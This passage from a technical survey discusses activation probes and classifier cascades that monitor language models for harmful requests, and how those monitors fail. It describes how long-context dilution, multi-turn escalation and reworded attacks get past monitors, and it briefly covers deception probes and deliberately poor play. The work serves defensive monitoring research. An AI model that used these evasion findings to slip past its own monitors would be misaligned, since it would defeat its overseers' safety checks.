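| Both in sequence | About 86 | About 500 | 15% |

The cascade catches about four fewer harmful exchanges than the second stage alone but causes only a twentieth as many false alarms. It also uses much less compute. If the second stage needs 20% of the main model's compute for each exchange it examines, running it on every exchange adds 20% to the main model's compute, while running it on 5% of exchanges adds about 1%. The first stage adds almost no compute if it is a probe on activations the model has already computed.

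The figure of 500 false alarms depends on the second stage's error rate on the exchanges that the first stage flagged. That rate is probably higher than its error rate on ordinary traffic, because if one monitor wrongly flags a chemistry student's question, another is more likely to do the same. If the second stage wrongly flagged 5% of these exchanges instead of 1%, it would raise about 2,500 false alarms. An operator should measure the second stage on escalated cases rather than multiply two rates from separate tests.

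These alarm counts also make human review practical only at the end of the cascade. At five minutes each, the 586 final alarms would take about 49 hours to review, while the 50,090 from the first stage would take more than 4,000. Reviewers would still find that six of every seven final alarms were false.

### Reusing activations to make monitoring cheaper

Anthropic first ran separate language models as jailbreak detectors, which it called Constitutional Classifiers because it trained them on data generated from a written set of rules. This was expensive. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues examined how much of the computation needed for screening the main model had already done, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*.

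The team trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about bioweapons. A linear probe on the main model's activations performed about as well as a separate classifier using 2% of the main model's compute. Retraining a copy of only the last layer did about as well as a separate classifier using 25% of the main model's compute. For commercial reasons, the team published only illustrative compute figures for its own methods, but a probe or a single layer plainly needs much less compute than another complete model.

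The method of pooling token scores mattered. The better probe keeps a running score that starts at 0. At each token, it averages the new token's score with the previous running score, and it outputs the highest running score it reaches. If four tokens score 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the running score peaks at 0.69. If only the second token scores 0.9 and the others score 0.1, it peaks at 0.48. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore flag the first prompt but not the second, which has only an isolated spike.

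The researchers measured detection only at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale so that the low rates counted as much as the high ones. They didn't use ordinary AUROC because it gives most of its weight to false positive rates too high for any product to be usable, so a monitor can have an excellent AUROC and still be useless at the threshold an operator needs.

As the first stage of a cascade, the probe cut costs to less than a tenth with no significant loss of performance. Some cascades did slightly better than the expensive second stage alone. The researchers think this is because the two stages made different mistakes, so the first filtered out many harmless prompts that the second would have flagged.

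That advantage might disappear against an attacker who adapts. None of the harmful test prompts were written to fool these probes. About 4,000 were reworked versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions, and about 2,500 came from people attacking other detectors. In this kind of cascade, a prompt that scores below the first threshold never reaches the stronger classifier.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

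Anthropic's next system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described in January 2026, is the best-documented gate of this kind in a commercial product. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

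The scores are logits, so 0 means a 50% probability of harm and higher scores mean a higher probability. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. If the classifier gives −1 instead, the final score is 0.65. With a final threshold of 0, the system would allow the first exchange and refuse the second, even though the classifier rates both as probably harmless.

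Anthropic ran this system as a shadow deployment, scoring real requests without controlling the replies. The test covered a month of production traffic starting December 1, 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the complete system flagged 0.05%, so roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges was flagged. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system used about 1% extra compute for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

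The paper compares four designs. Unlike the last-generation system, the exchange classifier reads the reply together with the prompt. The two-stage cascade runs a smaller language model before the exchange classifier.

| System | Compute, last generation = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
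| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and 8 times less than the cascade without a probe. Most of the reduction relative to that cascade comes from replacing its first-stage small language model, which accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute.

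The evidence on false alarms is more mixed. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% it had published for its original classifiers, a drop of 87%, but it measured only 0.073% for the last-generation system in the table. The final system also refuses slightly more traffic than the two-stage cascade, and the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

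The security result is encouraging but rests on very few events. In about 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours, testers found one serious vulnerability, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. At the two-stage cascade's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced 1.7 discoveries on average, so finding one is weak evidence that the new system is safer. The evidence that it uses much less compute is far stronger.

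### Training a probe to stop a reply midway

The probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, as NExT-Guard does, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph, because one of its two copies is labelled "harmful".

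Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to how they trained the probe. They averaged its logits over 16 consecutive tokens, so a single odd token couldn't dominate, and they weighted each position's error by a softmax of these averages. If three positions have averages of −3, −2 and 4, the last one gets 99.7% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily. This suits a gate that stops the reply the first time the score crosses the threshold.

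Both changes reduced the share of successful attacks in tests on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, and combining them worked best. Reading every layer also helped. The probe is useful even alongside a good classifier because, in a second experiment, its scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. The researchers chose that experiment's mixing weights on the same data they used to measure success, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

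This system uses raw activations throughout, so its success gives no reason to prefer the sparse features of a dictionary.

### Spending more compute only on hard inputs

A cascade requires training and running a second model. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) instead puts several stages inside one probe, called a truncated polynomial classifier. The first stage is a linear probe on the activations. The second adds products of two activations, the third products of three, and so on up to five. These products can capture combinations that matter only when all their parts are present.

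After each stage, the program converts the running total s into a probability that the prompt is harmful, and stops if that probability is close enough to 0 or 1. With a setting of 0.2, it stops below 0.2 or above 0.8. A prompt with s = −3 after the linear stage has a probability of 0.05, so the program passes it immediately. A prompt with s = 0.5 has a probability of 0.62 and goes on to the second stage. If that stage adds 1.2, the total of 1.7 gives a probability of 0.85, and the program stops with a verdict of "harmful".

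Oldfield and his co-authors learn 64 directions for each stage, take the activation vector's dot product with each direction, and raise the result to the second, third or higher power. For a vector of 5,000 entries, the second stage then needs about 320,000 weights. Giving every pair of activations its own weight would take 25 million at that stage alone, which would be impractical. The researchers train the stages one at a time and freeze the earlier ones, so every partial total works as a classifier.

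On WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, the full polynomial classifier beat a linear probe on all four language models tested, but only by 0.04 to 1.35 F1 points. Stopping early usually kept the full classifier's performance while using only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe. This saves little compute in absolute terms, because even the full classifier needs little compared with a language model.

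A threshold that looks safe on validation data can have quite different error rates on new prompts. In Oldfield and colleagues' test, F1 was about 97 to 98 on validation data drawn from the training set but 84 to 89 on the test set, a drop many times larger than the gain from the extra stages. They also found that adding stages sometimes made results worse, and they didn't study small training sets, where such a flexible probe could easily overfit.

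### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

A gate can pass a suspicious request to a model that is less able to do harm instead of refusing it, so a user with an innocent question still gets an answer. Several products now do this, but only some of their developers say that the gate reads activations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the cybersecurity safeguards in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. A probe on the model's internal activations screens all traffic and escalates suspicious cases to a language-model classifier. The system uses the verdicts of both the probe and the classifier to decide whether to block a request. On most interfaces, blocked requests then went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch.

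On a benchmark where models build software exploits, these safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flags came after an average of 27 turns, so the stronger model had often done a fair amount of work by then. Because the benchmark contains only offensive tasks, it doesn't measure false alarms.

Anthropic deliberately accepts many false positives. It sets the boundary with what it calls a safety margin, which also blocks requests that are probably harmless. This margin is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The launch version blocked almost everything in biology. In August 2026, after rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier, the company reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. Loosening the threshold alone would also have let through more harmful requests, whereas a better classifier can separate them from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's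 biology safeguards* (2026) describes the biology detectors as smaller AI systems and doesn't mention activations.

OpenAI's public descriptions also don't specify whether its monitors read text, activations or both. The company refers to "classifier-based monitors", which could mean any of these. In April 2026, its coding tool Codex sent requests with signs of suspicious cyber activity to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to Daniel Vaughan's developer's guide *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, when activity through its programming interface passes certain thresholds, the company may temporarily limit access to the model while it reviews what happened.

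Rerouting reduces the harm of a false alarm, which allows a lower threshold, but it can confuse people about which model answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers of Fable 5 couldn't readily tell whether they were measuring it or its weaker substitute. Anthropic lets users turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user chooses what to do next.

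### Routing by the chance of success

Most requests are harmless, and for these the practical question is which model can answer well at the lowest cost. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained a linear probe for each model in a pool to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would answer correctly. Their router picks the model with the highest value of

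predicted chance of success − λ × cost

where λ sets how much the operator cares about cost. Suppose λ is 0.2, a small model costs 0.1 and a large one costs 1. On an easy question, with predicted chances of 0.80 and 0.92, the small model wins by 0.78 to 0.72. On a hard one, with chances of 0.30 and 0.85, the large model wins by 0.65 to 0.28.

The pool contained two small models and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The router could therefore choose how long a model should reason as well as which model to use. It was compared with always using the high setting on three sets of mathematics problems:

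| Problems | Accuracy of the high setting | What the router achieved |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | Same accuracy at about 70% lower cost |
| AIME 2025 | 93.3% | Same accuracy for $1.15 instead of $1.75 |
| GSM8K | 94.4% | 94.5% for $0.34 instead of $2.40, by choosing a small model |

These savings are large, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the researchers reported the best trade-offs from many values of λ, whereas an operator has to choose one in advance. Each probe also reads its own model, so every model in the pool must process the question before the router can decide. The main cost figures leave out this processing because they count only the output.

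The signal weakens as models reason for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort on this task, but it was much worse than the linear probe at predicting how often the model would succeed over repeated attempts.

Reasoning length can't replace a probe's estimate of the chance of success, because GPT-OSS wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A rule that extended reasoning whenever it was already long would often waste compute. A probe that estimated the chance of success every few hundred tokens could in principle stop the reasoning once the estimate was high enough, or extend it while the estimate was low. Lugoloobi and colleagues read activations only before the answer began,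 so their savings come from choosing the effort in advance and don't show that stopping midway would work.

The same formula could compare other actions, such as searching a document collection before answering or passing the question to a person. Each action would need its own cost and estimate of success. For document search, an engineer could estimate success by recording how often the model answers correctly with and without the documents. The probes' results on mathematics and code do not guarantee that they would recognise when the model lacks a fact.

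The router subtracts a cost from a probability whatever the options are, so the probabilities have to be accurate. AUROC can't test this because it depends only on how the predictions are ranked, and halving every prediction leaves the ranking unchanged. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) therefore selects its probes by Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the result. For a prediction of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if the answer is right (result 1) and 0.81 if it is wrong (result 0). The paper also recalibrates the predictions across languages, since a probe trained on English questions may be too confident about the same model's answers in another language.

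### Routing from the text alone

Routers may not need to read activations at run time. In *Routing Without Embeddings*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary to design a router, then discarded the dictionary. They grouped the 16,384 sparse features of a Gemma dictionary into 128 families that tended to fire on the same documents. A language model then wrote a text-matching rule for each family, such as a count of punctuation marks or mathematical symbols, and refined the rule to follow the family's activity.

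A router using these 128 rules averaged 76.43% accuracy across four benchmarks. The best router using a neural network's representation of the question averaged 76.41%, and always choosing the best single model gave 73.50%. The rules took 2.2 milliseconds on a CPU, while one of the smaller neural networks took 19.5 milliseconds on a GPU.

The neural networks in this comparison were separate from the models that answered the questions, so the result doesn't test probes like those of Lugoloobi and colleagues, which clearly beat word counts on most of their tasks. It does give an operator a low-compute alternative to try first. The language model wrote the rules from descriptions of the features, so the method would be harder to apply to a dictionary without labels.

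## How monitors fail when inputs change

An operator measures a gate's error rates on a set of test inputs. Those rates can change drastically when users paste in whole codebases, switch languages or spread one request over ten messages, even if the model and the monitor are unchanged.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes how Google DeepMind tested its cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on inputs unlike their training data. The team trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short prompts. Neither the training data nor the data for setting thresholds contained any long prompts. The long test prompts ran to about 900,000 tokens, close to the most that Gemini accepts. The team made them by surrounding a short request with software repositories, with the attack at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Other tests used conversations that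 gradually turn malicious, known jailbreaks, and attacks that a language model had rewritten.

Building long test cases from short ones can leak training data into the test. The team excluded 1,711 of its 2,147 long attacks because they matched requests in the short training data.

### How averaging loses a short attack

The simplest probe in the study gives each token a linear score and averages the scores. It missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones.

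Suppose each token of a harmful passage scores 5, each ordinary token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a mean score above 0. A prompt with 100 harmful and 100 ordinary tokens has a mean of 2, so the probe flags it. If the same 100 harmful tokens are in a 900,000-token prompt, the mean is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, and the probe misses them. The harmful tokens would have to score about 9,000 each to raise the mean to 0.

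An attention probe weights tokens by relevance, but a long prompt can still dilute a harmful passage. If the softmax gives each harmful token about 400 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful passage gets 99.8% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 4.3% in the long one, because the 899,900 ordinary tokens together outweigh it. The probe's output then falls from about 5 to −0.74. The attention probe that Google trained on short prompts missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

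Classifiers that read text have a similar weakness. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid unsafe passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 safety classifiers. The average share of unsafe cases caught fell from 76% at about 250 words to 25% at about 32,000. When they instead filled the long texts with copies of the unsafe passage, detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the drop came from dilution by harmless text rather than from length. Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, the model that NExT-Guard reads, was one of the 15, and its detection rate on its strict setting fell from 88% to 33%.

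In the longest texts, the token that determines these classifiers' verdict attended three to five times less to the unsafe passage. A monitor that reads only the last token depends on attention to move information about the passage to that token, so better pooling can't help it. A monitor that scores every token reads the passage directly and may be less affected. Chen and colleagues' simplest fix is to split the text into chunks and check each one.

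### Taking the maximum

Google's first repair was to stop averaging. A small network turns each token's activations into a vector y, and the probe has several heads, each with its own weight vector v. For each head, the probe takes the highest score that any token reaches, then adds up the results:

score = Σ over heads of max over tokens (v · y)

When a monitor scores a prompt by its highest-scoring token, harmless tokens can't dilute the score, but each one adds a chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. The version with 20 heads missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts.

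The second repair looks for a cluster of suspicious tokens. For each window of ten consecutive tokens, the probe computes an attention-weighted average, where a is a token's attention weight and v is now its score:

window score = Σ(a × v) / Σa

The output is the highest window score. With equal weights, a ten-token window with one stray token scoring 5 and nine tokens scoring −1 averages −0.4, while a window of ten harmful tokens scoring 5 each averages 5. Prompt length doesn't affect either average, but a longer prompt has more windows that could be scored wrongly.

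| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Linear, peak of running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 14.15% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Maximum per head, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% | 38.52% |
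| Rolling windows with attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 35.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

The team chose the rolling-window probe for its further experiments. The probes use almost the same amount of compute, less than a ten-thousandth of what the language model uses, so the choice between them depends mainly on the errors they make.

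The published percentages are consistent with seven misses in a sample of 231 long attacks. If so, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%, rather than exactly 3.03%. The team also chose this probe after comparing designs on the test data, which tends to make the chosen design look better than it is. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the gap between 3% and 99%.

Training on long prompts also works, as the table shows, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for all those tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the program has to keep moving them in and out. The extra cost is a serious obstacle for a team trying 100 random starts of every design, but it may be acceptable to an operator who has chosen a design and needs to train it only once.

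### What better pooling doesn't fix

The selected probe still missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks and 42.46% of rewritten ones. The linear probe with a running average, the pooling method from Anthropic's earlier work, missed far fewer of both but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. No design was best on every test, and none of these monitors reliably catches someone deliberately trying to evade it.

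Google's cascade, which defers the probe's uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, recovers some of the losses. On the team's weighted error measure, the selected probe scored 2.64% and Flash alone scored 2.04%. Deferring about 8% of cases to Flash brought the error below both, though an appendix gives the share as nearer 3%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gain in accuracy is much less clear than the saving in compute.

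Deferring to a language model helps only if the probe gives borderline scores to the cases it gets wrong. In the dilution example, the mean-pooled probe gives the long attack almost the same score as a harmless prompt, so a cascade that defers only borderline scores would never send the attack to the language model. The pooling has to be fixed before deferral can help with this attack.

### Why the high-stakes probes seemed to generalise better

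McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging results in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which the model's output, such as medical advice, could have serious consequences. They trained only on synthetic examples from GPT-4o and tested on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental-health conversations and calls to software tools. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as that of medium-sized language models used as monitors.

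What the probes were meant to detect explains part of the difference. Whether a conversation is high-stakes usually depends on all of it, so averaging over tokens makes sense. Probes that used the whole text, including one that took a plain mean, did better than those that took a maximum. Averaging is less suited to detecting a cyberattack request in a codebase, where nearly all of the text is irrelevant.

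McKenzie and colleagues' test data was also easier than Google's. They had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, then removed from both the training and test sets any example rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. Google kept hard-to-classify cases, such as requests to review code for vulnerabilities, which look a lot like attacks. Since GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data for the high-stakes probes, any quirk in how it rated stakes would have affected both.

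The two papers also used different measures. A high AUROC, such as 0.91, can hide a low detection rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best high-stakes probe caught only 43% of the target cases, against 55% for the best language model. Google reported errors at a fixed threshold, which makes weaknesses easier to see. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but I would not conclude from these two papers that high-stakes probes are the more robust kind.

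Hand-written prompts exposed familiar faults. A question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" was classified as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency". In a small-scale example of dilution, a request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary.

### Probes that learn the dataset

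A probe can also fail because it has learned what distinguishes two collections of text instead of what makes one of them harmful, which is harder to notice than a change in input length. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same two datasets but fell sharply on other harmful datasets. One probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 29% of the requests in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench, two standard collections of harmful requests. Another probe on the same model, trained on a different harmful dataset, caught 7.5% and 15%.

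To find out what the probes had learned, researchers replaced the harmful content in requests but kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes on Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 75% to 91% of these harmless requests. Rephrasing the requests as well removed nearly all of the false alarms on the two datasets tested. In a separate test, harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, caused false alarms 40% to 80% of the time. A simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets.

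This result is partly due to the training data. With only one dataset on each side, any difference in style between the two can serve as a shortcut. More varied data would remove some of these shortcuts. The same applies to the question marks that DeepMind found in its data on harmful intent.

More varied training data doesn't always help. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, 2026) fine-tuned language models to recognise their own lies. AUROC reached 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, and mixing more datasets into the training didn't close the gap. A detector trained on models that denied having a particular ability worked on models that played chess badly on purpose, but not on unrelated lies. These detectors were complete fine-tuned models, so the problem isn't limited to small probes.

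Research on deception probes supports the same conclusion. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and identifies the make-up of their training data as the biggest difference between them. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. A single improved probe gained 0.032 in AUROC, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception gained 0.108. The larger gain depends on choosing probes with hindsight, but it is a good reason to use several narrow monitors when an operator knows which threats matter.

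Some probes still work when inputs change. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe that detects when a model has mixed up facts from its prompt. On all six models, the probe still outperformed the model's own confidence when the names, the surrounding text or the amount of distraction changed. With two of these changes at once, it did so on five of the six. Rakuten's classifiers also still worked when the inputs changed from synthetic to real messages. This may be because both tasks are less ambiguous than judging what is "harmful" or "deceptive".

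### Do causally relevant features hold up better?

If a probe fails because it reads something that merely correlates with the target, an obvious remedy is to read what the model actually uses. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao et al., 2025) tested this idea on a different problem, predicting whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly.

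In one of their tasks, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. To solve this systematically, it must compare the price with both. The researchers looked for the part of the activations that carries the result of this comparison by copying a candidate part from one prompt into another. If the answer changed as expected from the copied result, that part was a cause of the answer.

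They then used it to judge new prompts, in a method they call counterfactual simulation:

1. Record the model's answer to the new prompt and the value of the causal part.
2. Copy this value into several old prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Count how often the result agrees with the answer to the new prompt.

If 9 of 10 copies agree, the score is 0.9, and the answer to the new prompt is probably right. If only 5 agree, the model probably didn't reach its answer in the usual way.

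Changing the currency symbol in the price questions lowered the AUROC of an ordinary probe on the last token from 0.955 to 0.627, but lowered that of counterfactual simulation only from 0.907 to 0.856. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 changes tested across five tasks. A linear probe trained on the causal part itself fell from 0.955 to 0.693 under the same currency change, so reading from the right place helped a little, but most of the robustness came from checking that the mechanism still worked.

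This is encouraging for research on how models work, but hard to use in a gate. The method needs a known mechanism, and nobody has an equivalent description of how a model represents harmful intent. It also runs the model again for every copy. An operator with unlabelled features can instead prefer features whose removal has a specific effect on the output, then check whether they do better on changed inputs. Huang and colleagues' results make it plausible that they will, but don't show this for harm.

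Monitors may also gain little from reading a model's original computations. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to detect when a user's hint or an instruction hidden in a tool's output had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read the model's activations from the original run, while others read its activations on an altered copy of the transcript, such as one with the whole conversation packed into a single message. Using the original run improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. The advantage was larger on cases where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour, so the original computation does contain some extra information. But these monitors seem to rely mostly on the text's content, which would make them sensitive to changes in the text.

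### Choosing which changes to test

To test for these failures, the operator should keep whole data sources out of training, and test each change on harmless inputs as well as harmful ones. A random split of one dataset doesn't test for any of them. Holding out one type of attack isn't enough either if the training and test examples still come from the same collections, a gap that *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) identifies in earlier work on detecting prompt attacks.

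| Change | Target cases | Matching harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The same attack in 1,000, 30,000 and 900,000 tokens, at the start, middle and end | The same surrounding text without the attack |
| Number of turns | Requests that become harmful over several messages | Conversations on the same subject that stay harmless |
| Source | Each dataset left out of training in turn | Traffic from a different product |
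| Wording | Paraphrases of known attacks | Harmless requests with the same grammar or alarming words |
| Language and format | Translations, code, tables | Ordinary requests in the same languages and formats |
| Two changes at once | For example, a long prompt in another language | The same combination without the attack |

At least one kind of input change should be held out until the final test. Once an engineer has used long prompts to choose a pooling method, results on those prompts no longer show how the monitor will handle an unexpected change. For example, Google's automated search for probe designs trained every candidate on short prompts but included some long prompts in the score used to select designs, so its good results on long prompts don't come from a fully held-out test.

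### Setting the threshold on separate data

A probe usually separates its training examples better than new ones, so a threshold set on the training examples will seem to work better than it does. A similar problem arises when the threshold is set on the final test data, because the operator picks a value that happens to suit those examples. The operator should therefore set the threshold on separate data, with harmless examples that resemble real traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on curated prompts may have a very different false positive rate on what users write.

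*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a test of AI agents in which a threshold meant to keep the false positive rate below 10% flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases (18.67%). If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the data used to set the threshold, a rate this high would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time, so the inputs had almost certainly changed.

The paper also gives minimum sample sizes. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among n harmless cases. The operator can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below b if (1 − b)^n is at most 0.05. This requires 29 cases when b is 10% and 59 when it is 5%. By the same formula, 1% requires 299 cases and 0.1% requires 2,995. The cases must be independent, so a thousand variations on 23 templates count as only 23 cases.

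### Reporting each change separately

An average error can hide a monitor's failure on one type of input. On Google's weighted measure, the attention probe trained on short prompts had an error of 3.53%, not far from the selected probe's 2.64%, but it missed 88% of long attacks while the selected probe missed 3%. When Google gave missed attacks less weight, the attention probe had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.94% against 1.32%), even though it missed 92% of the long attacks and Flash missed 6%.

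David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested probes on 13 datasets, leaving each out of training in turn. Instructing the model to classify the input raised the probes' average AUROC by up to about 4 points. On one model, a vaguer instruction to read the message carefully helped on some datasets but cut AUROC on another from 83 to 63, so the average barely changed.

For each change in inputs, the operator should report the number of cases, the false positive and false negative rates (with margins of error) at the threshold chosen beforehand, and the AUROC. A word-count classifier on the same cases is a useful comparison, since a probe that does no better may only be detecting words.

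Reporting both the error rates and the AUROC also helps in choosing a repair. If the errors rise but the AUROC stays high, the monitor still ranks cases well and needs a different threshold, perhaps one for each range of prompt lengths. If the AUROC falls too, changing the threshold won't be enough, and the monitor needs better pooling or new training data. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes noticeably with just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would run. Once those examples have been used for training, the next test needs new ones.

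## What happens to a feature index when the dictionary or the model changes

A gate that blocks requests when feature 1,817 fires depends on both a dictionary and a model, and engineers change both from time to time. If they retrain the dictionary, index 1,817 will almost certainly refer to a different feature. If they fine-tune the model and keep the dictionary, feature 1,817 is still the same row of the encoder, but that row is now applied to different activations.

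### Why a retrained dictionary has new numbers

Training does not tie a feature to a particular index. If an engineer swaps rows 0 and 3 of the encoder and columns 0 and 3 of the decoder, the dictionary rebuilds every activation exactly as before, but two features have swapped indices. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, so a new seed produces a new order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries on Pythia 160M, a small open model, with the same data in the same order but different seeds. The feature for adverbs of frequency, such as "often", had index 1,817 in one dictionary and 66 in the other.

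Many features in one dictionary have no counterpart in the other, so a table translating old feature numbers into new ones would not solve the problem. Paulo and Belrose paired the features with the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each feature exactly one partner and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They did this once with the encoder rows and once with the decoder columns. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

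By this rule, the two Pythia dictionaries shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features each. Two Llama 3 8B dictionaries, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30%. Training more dictionaries slowly reduced the share of features found in only one. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one still appeared in none of the other eight.

A feature with a convincing label may not reappear in another dictionary. One Pythia feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test. Its closest match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.10 and fired on fragments of words. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that features will reappear either. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that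 when computing power is limited, a dictionary's reconstruction can stop improving while its features are still barely reproducible.

### What stable and unstable features do

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured seed stability one feature at a time. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. A feature's reappearance probability is the fraction of the other 95 dictionaries that contain a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of features had a probability of at least 0.95, which they call stable, and about 10% had a probability of at most 0.05, which they call unstable.

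The stable features carried most of the information the model uses. Setting them to zero made the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much worse. Setting four times as many unstable features to zero, to allow for how rarely they fire, did far less harm. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their machine-written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

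This only partly reassures an operator, because the experiment measured how much features matter for ordinary text. A monitor may rely on a feature that rarely fires and matters little for such text, and that feature might not survive retraining.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the individual directions of unstable features change from seed to seed but together cover much the same region of activation space, which has fewer dimensions than the region covered by the stable features. Unstable features are therefore not simply noise, since each dictionary divides up much the same region in a different way.

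A three-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose an old dictionary has features along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a new one has these three instead:

- a = (2/3, 2/3, −1/3)
- b = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)
- c = (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

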